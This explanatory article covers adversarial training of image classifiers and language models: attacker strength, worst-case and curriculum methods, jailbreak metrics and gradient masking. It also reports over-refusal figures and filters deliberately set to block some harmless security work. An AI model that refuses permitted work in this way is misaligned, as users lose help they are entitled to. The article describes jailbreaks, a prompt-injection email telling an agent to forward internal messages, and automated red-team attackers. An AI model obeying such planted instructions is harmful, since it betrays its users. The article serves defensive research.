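# Choosing how strong the attackers should be when training a safe model

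## What attacker strength means and how a model is trained against attackers

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resistant to attack. The developer builds inputs that cause the model to fail, then trains the model on them until it handles them. Researchers developed the method in the mid-2010s for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and developers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The developer can train the model against the most damaging attack the team can build, against attacks that start weak and grow stronger as the model improves, or against a mix that resembles what real users will try. These choices can lead to different models, and researchers disagree about which to make.

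### Safety training and the ways around it

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, which enables it to continue almost any passage, including dangerous ones. Developers then turn it into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. If the raters prefer a refusal when the request is harmful and a useful answer when it is harmless, the language model gradually learns to respond that way.

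The AI company Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to refuse to answer questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count such training as one of several barriers to misuse, which also include monitoring and limits on who gets access. They define misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.

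A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules despite its safety training. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a jailbreak attempt as transforming a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and sending the result. The attempt succeeds if a judge (a person or another model) finds that the response does what the original request asked for. The judge uses the original request because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

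In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to some address. A user asks an AI agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instruction, and if the attack works, it forwards the messages. The same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that follows the instruction. The user has asked for nothing wrong, so the agent should ignore the instruction and finish the summary rather than refuse.

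Developers search for such gaps by attacking their own models, which they call red-teaming. Shah and colleagues reason that if the developer's own team cannot cause harm with the model, an outsider cannot either, but they note that an outsider may put in far more effort. To compensate, they give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or defences set looser than the real ones. Adversarial training goes further by training the model on the attacks.

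### What makes an attacker strong

Attacker strength is how close an attacker comes to the most damaging input possible, given its access, skill, number of tries and computing budget. For image classifiers, strength depends mostly on two numbers, the size of the change allowed and the number of search steps. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) describe the usual set-up in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*. The attacker may change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, often 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Within that limit, it looks for the change that most increases the model's error by taking repeated small steps in the direction in which the error grows fastest. A larger allowed change makes the attacker stronger, and more search steps usually do too.

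Even there, the step count is only a proxy for attacker strength. One early curriculum method, which raised attacker strength as the model improved, assumed that more steps meant a stronger attack. Bai and colleagues note that such methods lacked a quantitative criterion for strength, and that another group supplied one by measuring how close the search was to converging.

Neither number carries over well to language. A prompt has no brightness scale on which to measure a change, and an attacker can replace every word as long as the response still serves the original aim, so the change has no natural size limit. Some attacks on language models run a long automated search over the text, but others are a single well-made story that a person typed in a minute, and counting search steps doesn't measure how dangerous that story is.

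Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model's internals. *SoK* separates white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and can compute directly which changes to a prompt will help, from black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read the replies. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) adds an intermediate grey-box case, where the attacker sees some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each word, but not the parameters. More access helps a given attacker, but a crude white-box search can still do less damage than a clever black-box prompt.

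Which attack is stronger also depends on the number of tries allowed and the target model. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran eleven black-box attacks and counted every prompt that reached the target model. On a small open model from Meta, they compared an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite prompts with one that only makes random changes to the wording. With five tries per request, the rewriting attack succeeded on 60.5% of harmful requests and the random attack on 43.5%. With a hundred tries, the random attack led 96.0% to 91.5%. At a hundred tries, the random attack also led on both of the open OpenAI models they tested (92.0% to 58.0% on one, 71.0% to 22.5% on the other), but it trailed on OpenAI's GPT-4o (54.5% to 85.0%).

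An attacker's computing budget is also separate from the number of tries it has. Attacks that use a second model need computation to run it, and He et al. found none that kept both this computation and the number of calls to the target low. The attack that made the fewest calls to the target rewrote its prompts many times before sending them. That suits an attacker who fears having an account banned, but not one with many accounts and little hardware.

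An attacker's skill includes both expertise in the field of harm and expertise in handling language models. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, scores the two separately. A seasoned hacker may be poor at getting round a model's refusals, while a hobbyist who is good at it may be unable to tell a working exploit from a useless one. The scale also rates how easily someone else could obtain a technique. This matters when estimating who will attack, because a casual user can paste in an expert's jailbreak once it is public.

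Finally, attacker strength depends on adaptation. An adaptive attacker adjusts to the defence it faces, while a fixed attacker replays a list of attacks. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed list of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, and its results for Fable 5.1 show how wide the gap can be. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.3% of the time on coding tasks. On a different set of 40 coding scenarios, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that learns from experience. Shade got 200 tries at each scenario and succeeded in 31 of the 40.

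Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage that real attackers seldom have. Shade was weaker in another way, because Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1, so Opus 5 looked safer. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. That version reversed the order, succeeding in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 and 56.87% on Fable 5.1.

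A safety filter diverted most of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the second test came through that older model. The reversal therefore matters to someone choosing between the two products, filters included, but it is weak evidence about how the underlying models compare.

Attackers can be only partially ordered by strength. An attacker that has everything another has and more, and makes full use of it, is at least as strong. For any other pair, which is stronger depends on the target and the budget. A developer who sets out to train against "the strongest attacker" has therefore already decided which resources to give that attacker.

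### The training objective

Nearly all of the methods in this debate can be written as one formula. The developer looks for the model settings, θ, that make the following sum as small as possible:

E[ L(θ, a(x)) ] + λ · E[ L(θ, z) ]

Here x is a harmful request and a(x) is what the model receives after attacker a has modified it. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model behaves badly. In the first term, that means the attack succeeds. In the second, it means the model refuses a harmless request z or answers it poorly. E is an average, taken in the first term over harmful requests and attackers, and in the second over harmless requests. The attackers are drawn from the attacker distribution P, which specifies what kinds of attacker there are and how often each appears. The weight λ sets how much performance on harmless requests counts relative to resistance to attack. The same formula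 works for prompt injection if x is the user's ordinary task and a(x) is that task with an instruction planted in the material the model is given.

Without the second term, a model can solve the training problem by refusing everything, which makes it useless. Xu and colleagues note that a defence which only ever returns safe-looking, empty answers can still score as robust. Image researchers faced a similar problem. The earliest adversarial training, in 2014, mixed altered and unaltered pictures, but some later work trained on altered pictures alone. In 2019 a method called TRADES returned to two terms, one for the error on the unaltered picture and one for how far the model's output moves under the worst permitted change, with a coefficient to balance them. Bai and colleagues report that it cut error rates by 10% on a standard set of small images, compared with the leading method trained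 only on altered pictures.

The dispute about attacker strength is largely about P. For each request, worst-case training puts all the weight on the single attack that does the most damage to the current model, so the average over attackers becomes a maximum. In practice, the developer uses the worst attack their search can find, which may be much less damaging than the worst one that exists.

A second approach lets P change during training. In a curriculum, the developer shifts weight from weak attackers to strong ones as the model improves. In co-training, the attacker is itself a model that learns alongside the defender, so P changes as the attacker does. This approach mostly concerns how training reaches its final attackers. A curriculum that ends on the strongest available attack finishes with the same attack as worst-case training, but its supporters argue that the gradual increase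 produces a better model.

The remaining option is to make P an estimate of the mix of attackers the model will face in use, each weighted by how often it appears. The formula then measures expected failure in deployment, if the estimate is accurate and stays accurate after release.

### Three attackers and two models

An invented example shows how much the choice of attacker strength matters. Suppose that casual attackers make 90% of all attempts on a model, skilled ones 9.9%, and experts 0.1%. Suppose also that a developer has two candidate models that are equally good on harmless requests.

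| Attacker | Share of attempts | Model A fails | Model B fails | A's failures per 100,000 attempts | B's failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90% | 1% | 3% | 900 | 2,700 |
| Skilled | 9.9% | 5% | 6% | 495 | 594 |
| Expert | 0.1% | 40% | 10% | 40 | 10 |
| All | 100% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 1,435 | 3,304 |

If P is set to the real mix, A does better, at 1.4% overall against 3.3% for B. If P puts all the weight on the most damaging attacker, B does better, because its worst case is 10% and A's is 40%. Both results are consistent with the facts.

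Experts have little effect on the overall rate. They account for 40 of A's 1,435 failures, and if A failed on every expert attempt, its overall rate would rise only from 1.44% to 1.50%. If the other two groups stayed in the same proportion to each other, experts would have to make about 6% of all attempts, sixty times their present share, for the two overall rates to be equal. An error that large in estimating P is possible when a technique leaks. The table also counts every failure equally, though an expert's success may do far more harm than a casual user's. Weighting failures by harm could reverse the comparison even if the mix of attackers stayed the same.

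The number of attempts also matters, because the table gives the model's chance of failing on a single attempt, and an expert can try again. If ten attempts were independent, an expert would succeed at least once 99.4% of the time against A and 65% of the time against B. B is still better, but "fails on 10%" understates the risk from an expert who keeps trying.

### Measuring failure

Attacker strength is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour, and the two can differ widely. The first Shade attacker succeeded on 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 78%.

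Researchers do confuse how well an attack works with how many tries it gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. If a single try works 1% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 0.98, so a gap like that may come entirely from the number of tries. The researchers also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2, an old Meta model with a reputation for caution. They sent each request 50 times with the randomness of the model's output turned up, and for 83% of the requests at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success.

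How fast the success rate climbs with more tries depends on how vulnerability is spread over the requests, which the one-try average doesn't show. For example, two models can each fail 1% of the time on a single try. In one, every request has the same 1% chance of getting through on each try. In the other, one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do. After 392 tries, the first model has failed on about 98% of requests and the second still on 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a general law, assuming that the chance of success varies from request to request according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N to the power −α. When the attack almost never works on many of the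 requests, α is small and the success rate climbs slowly.

The any-attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack in a test set succeeds. Suppose three attacks each work on 10% of requests, so their average success rate is 10%. The any-attack rate is also 10% if all three work on the same requests, but it is 30% if they work on entirely different ones. The any-attack rate is the relevant measure when an attacker can try all three. Adding attacks to the test set can raise this rate but cannot lower it, so any-attack rates are comparable only when they come from the same test set.

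All of these numbers depend on a judge that decides what counts as success, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is correct on 80% of each system's answers. Because the judge undercounts failures in one system and overcounts them in the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They argue more broadly that a success rate estimates a quantity defined by a standard of success, a distribution over harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A test therefore has its own attacker distribution, even if nobody wrote it down. A model trained and tested on the same attacker distribution P will look good, but the result is weak evidence about how it would do on any other.

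Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Some of it is deliberate. Anthropic describes setting the filters around its Fable 5 model with a "safety margin", so that they block some harmless security work in order to catch more dangerous work. To measure over-refusal in the model itself, without those filters, Anthropic sends it harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in seven languages and 16 policy areas, along with a matching set of harmful ones it should decline. With no standing instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests and handled 94.67% of the harmful ones safely. With the instructions Anthropic gives it in its consumer app, it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests and handled 99.53% of the harmful ones safely.

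## The case for training against the strongest attacker available

A test result depends on the mix of attackers in the test, and developers seldom know what mix a released model will face. Supporters of worst-case training want protection that holds for any mix, because attackers can study the model and choose their attacks after the developer has fixed it. If 99 kinds of attack fail and one works, attackers will switch to the one that works, so a good average over the hundred gives little protection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

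The claim that a model which resists the maximum also resists everything below it is simple mathematics. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so for any attacker distribution P over a set of attackers A,

E[ L(θ, a(x)) ] ≤ max over a in A of L(θ, a(x))

If the developer reduces the right-hand side to some small value, the expected loss is at most that value for any P, so the developer doesn't have to estimate P. In the invented example above, Model B fails on at most 10% of single attempts for any mix of casual, skilled and expert attackers. Model A's 1.4% failure rate holds only for one mix, and could rise towards 40% if experts became more common or their techniques spread.

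Tests of recent models give the argument some support. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports on four families of automated attack against three of Anthropic's Claude models. Fixed disguises for a harmful request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. If weak attacks already fail, more training on them adds little, though these results don't show how often real users mount strong ones.

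### The worst permitted input

The standard version of the method comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the picture. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that change no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. If the developer gets the expression close to zero, almost no permitted change fools the model, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one.

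Nobody can try every permitted change, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with the search by small steps mentioned earlier, called projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within the permitted range around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to increase the model's error.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in that direction.
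4. Pull any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge (the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train the model to give the correct label for the resulting picture.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is x′ = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) ), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, the limit was 8 brightness levels out of 255, and the attack took seven steps of 2 levels each. Seven steps can cover 14 levels, so the attack could reach the limit and still change direction.

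PGD could stop at a mildly bad input and miss a much worse one nearby. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The attack ended in many different places, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attacker would do much better than PGD, and that a model trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attackers. They compared this with cryptography, which is designed to be secure only against attackers with a feasible amount of computing.

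In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a network adversarially trained on handwritten digits still classified 89.3% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack tried. Without adversarial training, a much weaker attack cut the same kind of network's accuracy to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was 45.8%, which the paper called "far from satisfactory". Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks gave the same answer for every picture, even though they could learn the task from unaltered pictures.

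### False security from one-step attacks

Earlier developers had often trained against the fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation than projected gradient descent (PGD) because it computes the gradient once and takes a single full-sized step. Mądry and colleagues found that when the attack was allowed to change inputs by a large amount, networks trained this way overfitted to the narrow range of inputs it produced and had no resistance to PGD.

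*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives an explanation. A model can reach a near-perfect score in one-step training in two ways. It can become robust, so that no permitted input causes a high loss. Or the damaging inputs can remain while the model changes so that a single step no longer leads to them. In symbols, the second outcome is

L(θ, x_one-step, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

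There was evidence for the second outcome, that training had weakened the attack. One-step attacks on models trained this way produced pictures that even undefended models classified easily.

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) describes two remedies from earlier work. A developer can use a multi-step attack such as PGD, which takes more compute, or add attacks built against separately trained models, which the model being trained cannot influence. Mądry and colleagues considered the second remedy inadequate against a white-box attacker, because PGD run directly on the defended model still finds damaging inputs.

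They also gave an example of how misleading a weak attack can be as a test. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported in 2015 that a network kept 70% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an attacker who can change each pixel by a little over 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label, so the 70% reflected the weakness of the attack.

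### Searching for the worst text

The method is hard to apply to language models because text can't be changed in small steps. An attacker has to swap whole tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads), and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated white-box search for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a chosen harmful answer more likely. On a model with 7 billion parameters, one such search took 20 minutes, which is far too slow to run from scratch at every update. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), instead keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them gradually. At each update, it draws eight attacks from the pool, runs five steps of the search on them against the current model, and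 trains the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

The loss has three parts. The "away" loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. It is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1, so it falls most when the model unlearns the answers it is most likely to give. The "toward" loss falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. The third part is ordinary training on harmless conversations, which corresponds to the second term of the general formula in the previous section.

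GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the next most resistant models. R2D2 also reduced the success of every other attack in the benchmark, compared with a similar model trained without it, but the reduction was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second language model rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack.

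### Attacking the numbers behind the words

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this in a method they called continuous adversarial training. The attacker may shift each token's embedding by up to a distance ε, and takes ten gradient steps towards the shift that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. The developer then minimises

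−E[ log p(safe answer | x + δ) − log p(harmful answer | x + δ) ] − E[ log p(good answer | z) ]

where x + δ is the harmful request with shifted embeddings and z is a harmless request. The first bracket contains the toward and away losses in a slightly different form from R2D2's. Xhonneux and colleagues set cut-offs on both, so that training nearly stops pushing once the model has learned the lesson. They also built a variant, continuous-adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), which needs no harmless training data because it measures each answer's probability against that of the original model.

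An R2D2 attack takes about 128 times as much compute as an attack that shifts embeddings, and a full R2D2 training run takes at least 299 times as much as a run that uses embedding attacks. This makes it practical for the developer to compute a new embedding attack at every update. However, most shifted embeddings match no real token, so an attacker who can only type can never produce them. Experiments have to determine whether resistance to them also protects against text attacks.

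The results so far are encouraging. Xhonneux and colleagues trained four small models, and the average success rate of three text attacks fell on all of them, though an attack in which a second model rewrites the request still often worked on two. Robustness didn't improve when they repeated the CAPO fine-tuning without the embedding attacks, so the improvement came from the attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) tested six models against six text attacks, and continuous adversarial training lowered the success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations. The size of the gain varied a lot. GCG's success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% on one model, but only from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama 2.

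Xhonneux and colleagues also trained with one gradient step instead of ten and got similar robustness, which fits poorly with the history from image classification. One step was probably enough because the permitted shifts were small. Mądry and colleagues had noticed that the loss rises almost linearly for small changes, so one step ends up close to where PGD would.

Fu and Wang also offered a theory of why the protection carries over to text. They studied a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper limit on its error when an attacker alters the inputs themselves. The main part of that limit has σ⁴ + ε⁴ in its denominator, where σ is the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix (roughly, the least it stretches any direction). Training with a larger ε therefore lowers the limit. The proof makes the carry-over plausible,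 but lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a lower error. The limit also includes a constant that doesn't shrink as ε grows, and a chatbot is far more complicated than a linear model.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the model. Their attacker changes the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, at four points spread through the network to steer it towards a specific harmful answer. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning tends to suppress harmful abilities without removing them, and that an attack on deeper layers might reach the abilities themselves because those layers represent more abstract ideas. Training against an older, untargeted attacker, which only pushes the model away from the right answer, worked about as well against some attacks and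 much worse against others.

The researchers added embedding and latent attacks to ordinary refusal training on Meta's Llama 3. The rewriting attack's success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3%, and GCG's fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. On Llama 2, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The Llama 3 comparison doesn't show how much the latent attacks contributed, because the two kinds of attack were added together. The researchers could still break the Llama 3 model by hand, although they found it relatively difficult.

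### Combining text and embedding attacks

Embedding attacks stay near the original request, while a reworded request may be far from it. *MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines embedding attacks with rewording. Its method, MixAT, first rewrites the harmful request in one of 40 persuasive styles and then runs the embedding attack from the rewritten version. By default, it does this for half of the training batches and attacks the plain request in the other half. In the notation above, the attacker searches R(x) + B(ε), every rewording of x plus every embedding shift of size up to ε.

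They tested each model on 40 harmful requests, using six attacks plus the plain request. They summarise the any-attack success rate as under 20% for MixAT and over 50% for earlier defences. The results by model are more mixed:

| Model | No defence | Continuous adversarial training | Latent adversarial training | MixAT | MixAT with some GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
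| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | – | 7.5% | – |

The table gives the lowest rate for each earlier defence that Dékány and colleagues tested in several versions. On Llama 3, MixAT's rate was above 20%, and the best earlier defence's rate was below 50%. That defence was a latent-trained model released by its developers. When Dékány and colleagues retrained it with the public code, its rate was 67.5%.

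With only 40 requests, a measured rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 29%. MixAT's lead over continuous adversarial training is too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could explain smaller differences in the table.

The experiments also show why the combination works. On Zephyr, training on persuasive rewordings alone left an any-attack rate of 77.5%. Alternating between rewordings and embedding attacks lowered the rate to 22.5%, and running the embedding attack from the reworded request lowered it to 15%. The last version searches a larger set of inputs, in line with the worst-case argument. Updating the attacks during training also helps. When the researchers instead computed them all in advance, against the untrained model, the any-attack rate on Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%.

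MixAT's main remaining weakness was GCG. Using GCG attacks for 10% of the training examples helped, as the last column shows, but increased Zephyr's training time from about 2 hours to 16. Dékány and colleagues don't expect adversarial training to solve the problem alone, because adaptive attackers can invent strategies that training didn't cover.

### Between the average and the worst case

All of these methods look for a damaging version of each harmful request, but then average the losses over requests. A few requests on which the model still fails badly can get lost in that average. WARDEN, a method that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gives those requests more weight. Its central formula is

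T · log( E[ exp(L / T) ] )

where L is the loss on one example and T, the temperature, controls how much the largest losses count. Suppose that three examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. Their mean is 0.77. At a temperature of 1 the formula gives 1.18, and at 0.1 it gives 1.89, close to the maximum of 2.0. At a very high temperature it returns to the mean. During training, each example's influence is proportional to exp(L / T), so at a temperature of 1 the third example gets 76% of the weight, and at 0.1 it gets practically all of it.

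The formula comes from a worst-case problem in which an imagined opponent may change how often each training example appears, as long as the new frequencies stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original ones. The developer trains the model against the opponent's best choice. One version of WARDEN recalculates T for each batch from that limit, while another learns T gradually along with the model's parameters.

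Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to three existing methods and measured the average success rate of four kinds of attempt: plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, GCG, and another automated search. The table gives the rates with and without WARDEN. The WARDEN results are for the version that recalculates T, except with MixAT, where they tested only the version that learns T. With CAPO, recalculating T led to lower attack success than learning it, but with continuous adversarial training, learning T led to lower attack success on three of the four models.

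| Base method | Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 44.1% → 20.6% | 0% → 0.1% | – |
| Continuous adversarial training | 7.5% → 6.3% | 10.0% → 5.8% | 10.6% → 6.5% | 6.3% → 4.5% |
| MixAT | 1.3% → 0% | – | – | 3.1% → 1.3% |

WARDEN helped most where the base method had left many failures. The gains on MixAT are too small to mean much. On Llama 3, the entire improvement is that GCG succeeded on two of the 40 test requests instead of five.

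Moving further towards the worst case didn't keep helping. On Mistral with CAPO, attack success was lowest at a moderate distance and rose again when the opponent could change the frequencies more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training then concentrates on too few examples. The choice of temperature also mattered. When one of its components was fixed at a preset value, attack success was 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% for CAPO without WARDEN.

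WARDEN also covers less than the phrase "worst case" suggests. Its imagined opponent reweights training examples, not kinds of attacker. If the base method never produces a certain kind of attack, reweighting can't add it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that WARDEN inherits this limit.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The inequality at the start of this section is true, but it applies only to the actual maximum over a set that includes the attackers the model will meet. In practice, developers have neither the actual maximum nor such a set.

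The strongest attack found in training is only an estimate of the worst case. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 50.0% of pictures correctly under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% when the attack had 20 steps. That gap is modest, and their 100,000 restarts make it less likely that they missed a far more damaging attack on pictures, though they couldn't rule one out. Developers of language models have no comparable evidence for text. R2D2 runs five search steps at a time because a full search would take too long, and nobody knows how far its attacks fall short of the worst possible text.

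The bound also covers only attacks in the chosen set. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply when changes went slightly beyond that limit. The limits of the set are harder to define for language. A jailbreak that turns a request into a long story changes its words and length, so it falls outside any small region around the original embeddings and isn't covered by a bound on that region. A model can therefore resist a compute-intensive search and still fail on ordinary rewordings.

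The bound may be weak even near the original request. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes attacks on the embeddings of models defended by several methods. Unrestricted attacks essentially always succeeded, and the altered embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the originals. So text attacks on such models may have low success rates more because text is hard to search than because there are no damaging inputs nearby. That difficulty is still useful protection against someone who can only type, but it protects a model much less when its parameters are public, because anyone can then change its embeddings directly.

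Supporters can reply that these are reasons to search harder and over a larger set, as MixAT does. The strongest available attacker then changes whenever someone invents a better attack, so a developer who relies on the bound has to keep retraining.

### Gradient masking

A low loss under attack can also come from gradient masking, in which a defence makes damaging inputs harder for gradient-based attacks to find without removing them. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. But larger changes can move pixels to the next level, and the right combination of these changes can still fool the classifier. An attacker can find such a combination by ignoring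 the rounding step when computing the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that were supposed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven depended on masked gradients. The researchers designed attacks to get around the masking and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't depend on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

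Masking in those seven defences came from their design, but it can also arise during training, as it did with one-step attacks. Training rewards a model for low loss under the attack in use, and making that attack fail is one way to achieve it. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Random guessing finds damaging inputs that gradient search misses.
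- An attacker with no limit on the size of the change still fails some of the time.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the attacker's success.

According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a truly robust model shouldn't lose much accuracy when the attack is replaced with a stronger one. The fall from 50.0% to 45.8% on CIFAR-10 passes this check reasonably well.

R2D2 shows one of the warning signs. When Dékány and colleagues tested the released R2D2 model on 40 requests, GCG, which uses the model's gradients, succeeded on none, while persuasive rewordings, which need no access to the model's internals, succeeded on 65%. R2D2 may have taught the model to mask its gradients. Or the model may really resist the kind of added text it trained on, but never have learned to handle a different kind of input such as rewordings. A search that adds the same kind of text without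 using gradients would help to tell these explanations apart. If it succeeded often, masking would be more likely.

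## The case for raising attacker strength as the model learns

Worst-case training uses the strongest available attack from the first update, before the model can do its ordinary task. Supporters of a curriculum think this is too early. A model that can't yet tell a cat from a dog learns little about either from a picture of a cat altered to look as much like a dog as possible. It can lower its loss by memorising the altered training pictures, but that doesn't help with new ones. An attack just beyond the model's ability fools it by a small margin, so a small correction lets it resist. The developer can then strengthen the attack slightly and repeat. The idea comes from curriculum learning, a 2009 proposal to train models on easy examples before hard ones. That approach had made ordinary training faster and improved results on new data.

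There is good evidence that memorisation happens. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 against the seven-step PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues used. Its accuracy on test pictures under attack peaked at about 45% and then fell, while its accuracy on training pictures kept rising.

### Lessons with more and more search steps

Cai and colleagues' own method, curriculum adversarial training, measures attacker strength by the number of PGD steps. The total change allowed stays the same, so an attack with more steps takes smaller ones and can correct its direction more often. Training is divided into lessons:

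1. In lesson 0, train on unaltered pictures. In each later lesson l, train on pictures altered by an attack with l steps.
2. After each pass through the training data (an epoch), test the model on pictures held back from training. Count a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack of 0 to l steps.
3. When this score hasn't risen for ten epochs, go back to the version of the model with the best score and start the next lesson.
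4. Stop after the lesson with the maximum number of steps, which was 7 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

This basic version had a serious flaw, which was that the model lost its resistance to weaker attacks as it learned to resist stronger ones. On SVHN, a network's accuracy against six-step attacks fell from close to 100% after the seventh lesson to below 10% during the ninth. So a model that resists one attack may not withstand a seemingly weaker one with fewer steps.

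Cai and colleagues addressed this by mixing attack strengths within each batch. In lesson l, the developer divides the batch equally among unaltered pictures and attacks of 1 to l steps. The attacker distribution P therefore gains stronger attackers during training and keeps the weak ones. On SVHN, mixing raised accuracy against all attacks of up to ten steps from 10.72% to 79.02% for the same type of network.

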